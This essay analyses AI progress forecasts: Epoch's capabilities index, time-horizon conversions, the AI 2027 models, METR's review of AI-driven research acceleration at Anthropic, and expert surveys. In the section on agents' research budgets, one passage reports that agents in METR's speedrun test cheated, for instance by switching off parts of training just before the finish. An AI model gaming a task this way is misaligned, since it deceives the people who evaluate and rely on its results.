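Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models not trained to do this had improved by 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024 and estimated about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. The two analyses agree closely on the current pace but less well on the earlier pace. The 8-point estimate used models going back to December 2021, and Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

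It is harder to say whether progress in general has accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had accelerated on three of the measures: the index, METR's time horizon and a combined score for mathematics. Separate straight lines for models with and without reasoning fitted these three best, with a one-off jump between the lines and a slope two to three times steeper for the reasoning models. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on this setting in training.

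The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of mathematics and programming tasks whose answers a program can check, so they are weak evidence of faster progress on other work. WeirdML is equally weak evidence of a steady pace, because it has only about a year of results from before the reasoning models.

Ho and colleagues built a test to detect accelerations in the index. In the real data, it found that growth became 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. But in simulated data with no acceleration, the test falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it only to flag changes worth investigating.

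Epoch's trend line predicts a score of 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90% chance that a new leading model would score between 165 and 174. GPT-6 Astra was on the line in September, but Claude Fable 5.2's record of 174 is at the top of the range, about five months ahead of the trend. Scores for leading models are uncertain by around three points in either direction, so one high result doesn't establish a faster trend. Anthropic's internal version of the index has risen faster since October 2025, according to Naam, and researchers disagree about how much of the speedup is due to AI's help with research.

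Because the index measures results, extending its line assumes that whatever has driven it will continue. Ho and colleagues estimate that if training computation stopped increasing, better algorithms alone would provide a little over half of the current growth, or seven to eight points a year instead of 14. Their full range is about 3 to 13 points, so a forecaster who expects spending to level off has little idea how much the index would slow.

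### From points to hours

An index score means little to most readers, so forecasters often convert it into a time horizon, as Naam did. His conversion rate is about five index points per doubling of the 80% time horizon, so a rise of 14.5 points a year corresponds to 2.9 doublings a year, or one about every four months.

Ho and colleagues made a similar conversion for the 50% horizon. On the scale in their paper, it is

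horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

This also implies a doubling about every four months at the measured rate of progress, although the paper's main text gives five. Both results are close to the 3.6 months in METR's November update.

They then extended the line to October 2028 and got a horizon of 17 weeks. The formula gives roughly 1,900 hours at their projected score, which is 11 weeks around the clock or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. The 17 weeks are therefore probably also counted around the clock, which would mean the forecast is for tasks that take a person about a year or more of normal work.

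Index scores and horizons both rose steadily over the same years, so they would be closely correlated even if they were otherwise unrelated. The formula's R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit, is therefore limited evidence that index scores predict horizons. Comparing models with the same index score is a better test. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both score 150, but METR estimated their horizons at 214 and 320 minutes. Single benchmarks can predict horizons much less accurately. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified scores were worse than guessing the average horizon, even though that benchmark and METR's tasks both consist mostly of software tasks.

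The number of points per doubling of the 50% horizon also changes along the scale. It was about four between GPT-4 and GPT-5 and fewer than three between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, though METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain.

Small differences in the conversion rate between points and horizon doublings greatly change the estimates for newer models, which are beyond the range METR could measure when forecasters worked out the rate. Fable 5.2 scores 24 points higher than GPT-5. Its 50% horizon is about 230 hours if each doubling takes four points, but about 57 hours if each takes six. We can't tell from METR's earlier tasks which is closer. An inferred horizon for such a model is therefore a forecast, and comparing it with real work tests the conversion as well as the model.

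### Checking a forecast from 2025

In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used a combined score to forecast how agents would do on three benchmarks in January 2026, a date that has now passed. They first projected this score, a general measure of ability, from models' release dates, then used it to predict the benchmark scores.

They had compared six versions of the method by hiding later results for 38 models and trying to predict them. Predicting scores directly from release dates gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Using the dates to predict a combined benchmark score, similar to Epoch's index, and then predicting individual scores from that cut the error to 8.2 points. Using Elo ratings, which rank chatbots by which answers users prefer, as the intermediate step gave an error of 9.5 points. Predictions from training computation were less accurate than those from release dates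 in two of the three comparisons. They chose Elo ratings for their forecasts because these were available for nearly all leading models. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the comparison is weak evidence of accuracy a year ahead.

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 54% for agents in a simple harness and 87% for the best available setup (elsewhere the paper gives 55% and 85%). The best published score in February 2026 was 80.9%, so the higher forecast was about six points too high. The forecast curve allowed scores of up to 100% and was on course to reach 90% in March 2026. Faulty tasks probably limit models that haven't memorised the answers to about 84%, and extending a trend in ability could not have revealed that limit.

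The forecast for a simple harness was wrong in the opposite direction, and by much more. When Pimpale and colleagues made their forecast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% in their own simple harness and 62% in the best public harness, and they expected a large gap to remain. By the end of 2025, the best models scored about 74% in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives them little more than a command line. Models had learned to do much of what elaborate harnesses had done for them.

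Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores of 55% and 66% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. Anthropic reported in autumn 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 76.5% of the challenges when allowed ten attempts at each. Allowing ten attempts raises the score, but the forecasts were probably still too low. Pimpale and colleagues had warned of this, because they based almost all of their forecasts on models from before reasoning models were introduced.

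Their third benchmark, RE-Bench, tests machine learning research engineering, and a score of 1 matches human experts. They forecast a score of 0.73 for January 2026 and expert level around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. That interval spans nearly eight years, so few outcomes would contradict the forecast.

### What a single number leaves out

Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but 167 for software. Using the overall index to forecast when AI will take over coding would therefore put the two models in the wrong order. If the separate scores are comparable, Astra is six points weaker at software than at mathematics,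 which is about five months of progress at the current rate.

OpenAI describes Astra as state of the art in software engineering. This may be consistent with Epoch's result, because which model leads can depend on the benchmarks chosen. Even within one benchmark, a model can improve in some ways and get worse in others. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra's work on AA-Briefcase, the test built from long office projects, was better overall than GPT-5.6 Sol's but less well presented.

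Such differences follow a pattern in an analysis cited by Ho and colleagues, where two numbers explained most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first was close to the index. The second, which the analysis's author called "Claudiness", was high for models that were strong at coding but weak at mathematics and interpreting images. One number is enough to rank a 2026 model above a 2023 one, but it is much less useful for choosing between two leading models or predicting when AI will reach a milestone in one kind of work.

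The index also has no score that represents a typical worker or an expert. Two models fix its scale. Ho and colleagues suggest measuring progress in jumps the size of the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but this only compares future models with past ones.

Adding people's benchmark scores to the formula wouldn't solve the problem, because the formula allows only one capability value for each test-taker. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, members of the public would rank far above the version of o3 that scored 3%, but they would rank far below it on graduate-level science questions. Any single human score would therefore depend mostly on which benchmarks went into it. Epoch's trend line reaches about 197 in November 2028. Even if that forecast proves exactly right, an employer won't be able to tell from it whether agents can do her staff's work.

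## How do forecasts change if AI speeds up its own development?

Epoch AI draws its trend line by assuming that its index will keep rising at the pace of the past two years. People did most of the research behind that rise. If agents take over a growing share of it, better models will speed up the research that produces the next models, and a straight line through past scores will give dates that are too late. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. Forecasts that include it depend heavily on how strong it is, and until November 2026 outsiders had very little evidence about that from inside an AI company.

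### From a time horizon to an automated researcher

The best-known forecast in which AI speeds up its own development is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding at a leading company in early 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. Later in 2025, the group built the AI Futures Model, for which it changed much of the mathematics but kept the same order of steps.

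The forecaster first chooses the time horizon at which an agent would count as an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. She then projects METR's trend until it reaches that horizon. Finally, she estimates the uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a given kind of work, and shortens the later steps accordingly. If people alone would need four years to get from the automated coder to the next milestone, and AI makes progress five times as fast, she allows just under ten months. The later model also includes the smaller speedups that come before the automated coder.

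The choice of horizon is close to a guess. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, list it among the "huge weaknesses" of their method, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder or whether any finite one does. In August 2026 they added a method they prefer, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, called uplift. They project uplift minus one, since an uplift of one means no speedup. For example, if engineers now work three times as fast and an automated coder would be equivalent to an uplift of 33, uplift minus one has to grow from 2 to 32, which takes four doublings. This method avoids choosing a horizon but requires good measurements of uplift, which are scarce.

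### How one assumption can settle the date

The AI Futures Project's forecasters have also disagreed with their critics about the shape of the time-horizon trend. In one version of the *AI 2027* calculations, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D days, n doublings take

D × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

Under this assumption, infinitely many doublings fit into 10D, ten times the length of the first interval. The table below starts from METR's latest doubling time of 110 days and compares this assumption with two others. From Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon, five doublings lead to about a month of work, ten to nearly three years, and twenty to about 2,800 years.

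| Doublings needed | Each takes 10% longer | All take 110 days | Each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 years | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| 10 | 4.8 years | 3.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 20 | 17.2 years | 6.0 years | 2.6 years |
| Infinitely many | Never | Never | 3.0 years |

The assumed change in doubling time has little effect on a forecast when the threshold is only five doublings away, but for a more distant threshold it matters more than anything METR has measured.

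In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Its main objection was that the forecasters had put a large share of their probability on the accelerating curve with little evidence from the data, and that the curve then made the data almost irrelevant. An agent with a horizon a thousand times shorter than today's would need ten extra doublings. With a constant doubling time, the extra doublings would delay a forecast by three years. If the curve accelerates as in the table, needing twenty doublings instead of ten would delay it by only about eight months. titotal also objected that extending the model's assumed near-future speedups backwards produced an implausible history.

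Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, agreed with some of the criticisms and revised the model, but defended the accelerating curve. He argued that an AI that could do everything people do would have no maximum task length, so its horizon would be infinite, which an ordinary exponential never reaches. He also expected each doubling of the horizon to require fewer new skills. An hour's work may require skills that a minute's work doesn't, but someone who can manage a one-year project already has most of the skills for a two-year project.

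The argument about infinity is weaker than it seems, because people also fail at long tasks. METR's contractors completed only about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so an agent could match them with a finite horizon. Even if the curve must eventually steepen, the argument doesn't establish when it will, or why each doubling should take 10% less time than the last rather than 2% less. The argument about skills is more plausible, but METR's recent doubling times have not steadily shortened.

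### When does the loop sustain itself?

AI can speed up research without setting off an explosion, because research also gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Economists have a standard way to compare the two effects. Let r be the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when researchers double their total effort to date. Each new doubling then takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so the next doubling takes

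2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last one. If r is 1, the doublings come at a constant pace. If r is 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the one before, so progress slows even though AI does all the work. If r is 1.18, each takes 10% less time, as in the disputed version of *AI 2027*. Forecasters call the case where r exceeds 1 a software-only singularity, because progress keeps accelerating without any new hardware.

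Even if AI has doubled the speed of a company's research, the feedback may still be too weak to sustain itself. The doubling doesn't show that the next improvement will lead to an even larger one, especially while people still do much of the work and the company keeps buying chips.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The first detailed outside evidence about AI speeding up its own development came on 5 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to extracts in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys and the company's spending on its own agents. It also interviewed about 15 employees.

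METR relied partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on it before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR puts the ratio of the two rates at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Considering all the evidence, most of the METR staff on the project believe that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

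The estimate depends on choices in the analysis. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The estimate also depends on unreleased models. Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7, and Infobae says METR's figure is higher because it covers these newer models.

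METR then guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. In a podcast episode about the findings, Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. Scores also began rising faster around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, which fits METR's guess. But a model takes months to develop, so a tool that became useful in October 2025 should have affected the scores only later. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

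Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, a fact METR was allowed to disclose. The report adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even someone who read the full document of about 100 pages might not agree with the conclusion. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what drives the speedup could show others how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

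METR is a reasonably independent judge. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic also had no obvious interest in the result, because a twofold speedup, with AI compressing two years of progress into one, would cross a threshold in its own safety policy. In August the company had said that progress was less than twice as fast as before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Rodriguez reports that METR got a ratio of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers, and that the company has since told prospective investors that it has crossed the twofold threshold.

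### A steeper line or a single step?

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed another explanation for the scores. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, which could have caused a one-off jump. Rodriguez reports that after allowing for such a jump, the trend line rises only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

The two readings fit the past year almost equally well but lead to different forecasts. A steady gain of 29 points a year and Ord's reading, a jump of eight points followed by 21 a year, both give a total of 29 after twelve months. In the second year, the steady rate adds 29 points and Ord's adds only 21. If AI caused 80% of the smaller acceleration on Ord's reading, it made progress about 1.3 times as fast, rather than 1.7 times. The lower figure is at the top of the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI risk,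 had expected for the year.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos and a steeper slope afterwards fit well together. The slope after the jump was 1.63 or 1.69 times the earlier one, depending on when it started. These are a forum user's refits of a published chart, with few models and wide error bars, but they suggest that a jump needn't remove most of the acceleration. dprkay's own guess is that progress is now about twice as fast, after running at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026.

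Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence other than the test scores, which are only the part Anthropic let it publish. METR does say that the unpublished evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously. That should make the higher figure somewhat more credible to a reader who trusts METR, but it can't settle an argument about the chart.

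OpenAI's record is harder to explain by coding agents speeding up AI development. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the doubling in the industry's pace in 2024 came from OpenAI, which sped up when it introduced reasoning models. OpenAI's pace has been roughly steady since. Anthropic's pace didn't change in this way in 2024, but it similarly doubled in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the first doubling, because agents weren't good enough at the time, so nostalgebraist suggests that the second could be the same advance in reinforcement learning reaching Anthropic a year later.

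I would take this objection most seriously. OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, so if agents had doubled the pace of research, its scores should show a second acceleration. They may lack one because OpenAI's unreleased models are further ahead, or because its research has met limits that Anthropic's hasn't. But if Anthropic was catching up, that would also explain why its speedup shrinks to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Rodriguez says METR considers this possible, but also considers it possible that Anthropic's models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals' were. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to cast doubt on the result using public data, but ended up convinced that the result was right.

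Faster growth in other inputs may also explain the acceleration. Naam summarises an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, but leave open how much came from AI. This needn't contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute, because a company can also hire more researchers, buy more data or run more experiments. According to dprkay, two of the 11 researchers quoted by METR mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

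### Twelve times as productive?

Anthropic's employees gave much larger numbers in informal Slack polls. Those using the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double what staff had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

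METR called the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae, because people answered with little effort and one person's speedup isn't the same as the company's. The second reason is enough to reconcile the polls with a twofold speedup. If AI makes 55% of the work behind a new model 12 times as fast and leaves the other 45% unchanged, the whole takes about half as long. Even if AI made that 55% infinitely fast, the whole would still take 45% as long, so the answers to the poll could double again with almost no effect on the release date.

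People are also poor judges of their own speed, as METR's 2025 trial with open-source developers showed. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. One comment in the forum thread *wunan's Shortform* cites an earlier survey of heavy users in which a minority with very high answers pulled the mean uplift above 3, while the median was 2.

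Part of the apparent gain is work that nobody would otherwise have done. HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari* reports on an August 2025 study of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers, in which such tasks made up 27% of the work done with Claude's help. These tasks may be worth doing now that they take little effort, but an employee who counts them at full value will overstate how much faster she does the work that matters, because she previously judged them not worth her time.

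The share of code that AI writes is an even worse measure. Suppose a team writes as much code by hand as before, and its agents add nine times as much, mostly test scripts and charts that the team would otherwise have done without. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the team's research may be hardly any faster. The share also leaves out the time people spend specifying and reviewing the code. It is good evidence that engineers have changed how they work, but nobody can convert it into an uplift.

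Anthropic's figures for AI-led research come closer to what forecasters need. Rodriguez reports that in early 2026 Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish, and that by August it did about a quarter, with people still supervising. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the non-profit 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead most of its internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to full automation by the end of that year.

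The shape of the curve again greatly affects the forecast date. If the share of a company's research tasks that is automated rose from 1% to 26% in the six months to August, a straight line through those values would reach 90% in late November 2027, and a logistic curve would reach it around the end of January 2027. Neither curve accounts for the possibility that the last tenth of the tasks is much harder than the first. If those tasks include deciding what to work on, a company could automate 90% of its research tasks and still spend most of its time waiting for people.

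### Agents with their own research budget

METR has also measured what agents add to research when they work alone, using a metric called the expenditure horizon. This is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement, counting labour, the agent's running costs and the computing used for experiments. The agent is better value than the person only below that budget.

The first test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of labor for every 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of those hours went into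 ideas that failed.

METR gave each agent up to $10,000 and started it from a record set in March 2026. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR checked the agents' claims and found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 had gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At $2,500 for each 1%, people would have gained about 4% with $10,000. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but that most just adjusted settings. The agents cheated several times, for instance by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

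The contest is a demanding test because volunteers had already found the easy improvements. The human cost figure is also very uncertain, and METR tested none of the models released since mid-2026. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that agents working alone caused much of Anthropic's acceleration, at least before the newest models. Staff also told METR in interviews that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though there were signs that work done entirely by AI would soon matter more. The expenditure horizon can't measure that assistance, because no person takes part. Measuring it would require an experiment in which the same researchers worked with and without AI.

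### What would slow the loop?

Better software can supply more research labour almost at once, but experiments still need computing power. An Anthropic researcher told METR that the company had found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Each trial uses computing power, however. If one idea in 20 works, a team that wants ten times as many discoveries has to test ten times as many ideas, which takes ten times the computing power. Some experiments also take weeks because researchers have to train a large model to see the result, and more labour doesn't shorten that wait.

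Good judgment about which ideas to test, which the AI Futures Project calls "research taste", can make up for scarce computing power. A researcher whose ideas work one time in ten makes twice as many discoveries from the same number of experiments as one whose ideas work one time in 20. The shortage of computing power will matter less if agents acquire that judgment. Otherwise, companies will have an enormous number of AI coders but the same few people deciding what to build. The AI Futures Project therefore now pays more attention to research taste than to coding. Training agents to have research taste is difficult because it may take months to see whether a research decision was good.

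Money could also run short. dprkay notes that daily AI spending by OpenAI's 90th-percentile researcher doubled to about $7,500 between 10 July and 15 August 2026. Four more doublings would take it to $120,000 a day, although OpenAI pays less for the computing than it charges outsiders. dprkay also suspects that reinforcement learning already takes up too much of the training budget for its share to double again, which would remove one of the sources of recent growth.

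METR looked for limits in algorithms, training compute, computing for experiments and data, and found nothing likely to stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this conclusion, because its view of several bottlenecks changed as it learned more. Anthropic redacted the analysis. A bottleneck can also go unnoticed until other work speeds up. If experiments that nobody can shorten take up 30% of a research project's time, doubling the speed of everything else cuts the project to 65% of its former length, and the limit is barely noticeable. If everything else became twelve times as fast, those experiments would take up more than four-fifths of the project's time. Further speedups elsewhere could never make the whole project more than 3.3 times as fast as it was originally.

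### The forecast after METR's report

Five days after METR published its findings, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They define this milestone roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Lifland's previous median for the superhuman researcher was about 2030, according to Zvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

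The update starts from METR's estimates. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast. Achieving that would take much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. If only half of progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from more computing power, AI would have to make algorithmic progress 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. If algorithmic progress also rises only with the 0.4th power of research labour, because experiments are scarce, AI would have to supply the equivalent of nine times as many researchers. The 0.4 is illustrative, but any forecast of this kind needs a value for that exponent.

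Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the extra uplift from each index point | July or December 2027 |
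| Extrapolation of Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

The agreement among these dates is weaker support for them than it seems, because the methods share much of their evidence, most of it from one company. Several also rely on the self-reports that METR considers weak. Only the first method allows for further acceleration from automation, which is one reason it gives the earliest date.

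That first estimate also relies on a few extreme runs of the model. In August, even the project's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. The forecasters discarded every run that didn't reach that speed, and in the few that remained, AI typically already had the research taste of a median human researcher. Since the result was so unlikely under the model, AI may be improving faster than expected, the model may be wrong in some other way, or the measurement may be too high. The forecasters discuss possible faults in the model but say they reached no strong conclusions.

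Also requiring a speedup of only 1.2 in May 2026 moved the dates later, though two such points still leave an enormous range. Between May and November, the excess over normal speed would have grown from 0.2 to 0.7. If it keeps growing by the same factor every six months, progress will be nearly ten times as fast as normal by November 2027, compared with 2.7 times if it keeps growing by the same amount.

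Lifland and colleagues say a 1.7-fold speedup in AI research puts the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Yet Naam finds that the scenario overestimated the length of task that agents can handle in real research by a factor of more than 100. If both are right, the speedup happened without the long-horizon agents that were supposed to cause it, and forecasters misjudged how task length translates into faster research. That is a reason to measure the speedup directly, as the *AI 2027* project has begun to do, but it also means that METR's long and fairly regular time-horizon trend supports the forecast much less than it once did.

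Other people who accept METR's findings disagree about how much to change their forecasts. Shlegeris puts the chance that AI companies build superintelligence within a year at about one in three, and Greenblatt now thinks it could come within one to two years. Zvi, who considers the situation grim, still gives less than even odds to a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. I think the evidence supports Zvi's estimate better than the project's forecast, because the case for 2027 depends on METR's central estimate being right, AI causing most of the acceleration, and the feedback loop continuing to strengthen despite limits on experiments and judgment.

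Results from Anthropic's next models will help to distinguish between the explanations, but slowly. If Ord is right about the jump, Anthropic's index should rise by about ten points in the next six months. It should rise by about 14 or 15 if the pace has doubled, and by more if the pace is still accelerating. Scores for leading models on Epoch's similar index are uncertain by around three points either way, so six months of results may not be enough to tell these cases apart. The earliest of the project's dates will have passed by then.

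## What do experts expect, and how accurate have forecasts been?

The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 comes from a few people and relies heavily on one company's data. Larger groups of researchers and experienced forecasters mostly give later dates, partly because they are answering questions about a much wider range of work. Surveys, standing panels and forecasting platforms collect these opinions and combine them into one date in different ways.

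### How many opinions become one date

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI venues. It asks some of them for the years by which a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and others for the chance that it happens within given numbers of years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts then fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Both steps involve judgment. AI Impacts normally averages the curves and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. If three researchers give a milestone a 90%, 30% and 30% chance of happening by 2040, the average is 50% and the combined forecast is 2040, even though two of the three think it unlikely by then.

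The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, as well as a separate group from the general public. The institute surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can see whether individuals have changed their minds. When surveys use new respondents each time, the results may differ because different people answered.

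Some of its questions have no objective answer, so the institute asks what panellists will say in the future. One question asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030. Someone who is sure that a quarter of the panel will choose it should answer 25%, even if she sees no chance that a majority will. The institute at first reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress, and corrected the wording after a reader objected.

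On forecasting platforms, people can revise their forecasts at any time, and a scoring rule rewards accuracy. A common rule, the Brier score, is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability a forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance gets the best expected score by saying 70%, so she gains nothing by exaggerating.

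Prediction markets reward forecasters with money instead of scores, and this works poorly for distant events. Sarma and colleagues point out that a bet on AGI can tie up a person's money for decades. If savings earn 4% a year, someone certain that AGI will arrive in 2050 should pay no more than about 39 cents today for a contract that pays a dollar that year. That price would normally be read as a 39% chance, even though the buyer has no doubt. Few people trade on such questions, so a rich participant could also move the price.

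### What the groups expect now

Portfolio reports that the newest AI Impacts survey took place in December 2024 and that AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, so the respondents had not seen any of the models released in between. The Metaculus dates below come from the platform's list of questions on 26 July 2026.

| Respondents | Asked | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,580 published AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
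| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | April to May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | April to May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2047, on the same condition |
| About 1,900 Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| About 1,800 Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |

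Metaculus gives the earliest dates, but its criteria for AGI are easier to meet than many definitions. Under a loose enough definition, some researchers think AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on an October poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said that AGI exists, and another 24% expected it within two years. The poll was small and online, so the percentages are rough, but such answers would be very strange under the institute's much stricter definition.

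A single median also doesn't show how uncertain experts are. Experts on the institute's panel gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive before 2039 and a 25% chance that it would arrive after 2065, again assuming that it arrives this century. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and half to differences between the experts' central estimates. For example, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize) by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

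Forecasts have also moved earlier. AI Impacts' median forecast for when machines could do every task was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. According to Sarma and colleagues, the Metaculus median for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to 2033 in early 2026. If forecasters used all the available evidence, their next revision should be about as likely to go later as earlier, because they would already have allowed for any change they could foresee. Three revisions in the same direction are weak evidence of a bias, since three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. The size of the shift is stronger evidence, as the expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024.

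Individual forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, after moving it later the year before. The AI Futures Project attributes this partly to new results suggesting a faster trend in time horizons. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

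### Every task or every occupation

In 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers when machines will be able to do every task, and the median answer was 2047. The median for the full automation of every occupation was 2116, which is 69 years later, even though occupations are made up of tasks.

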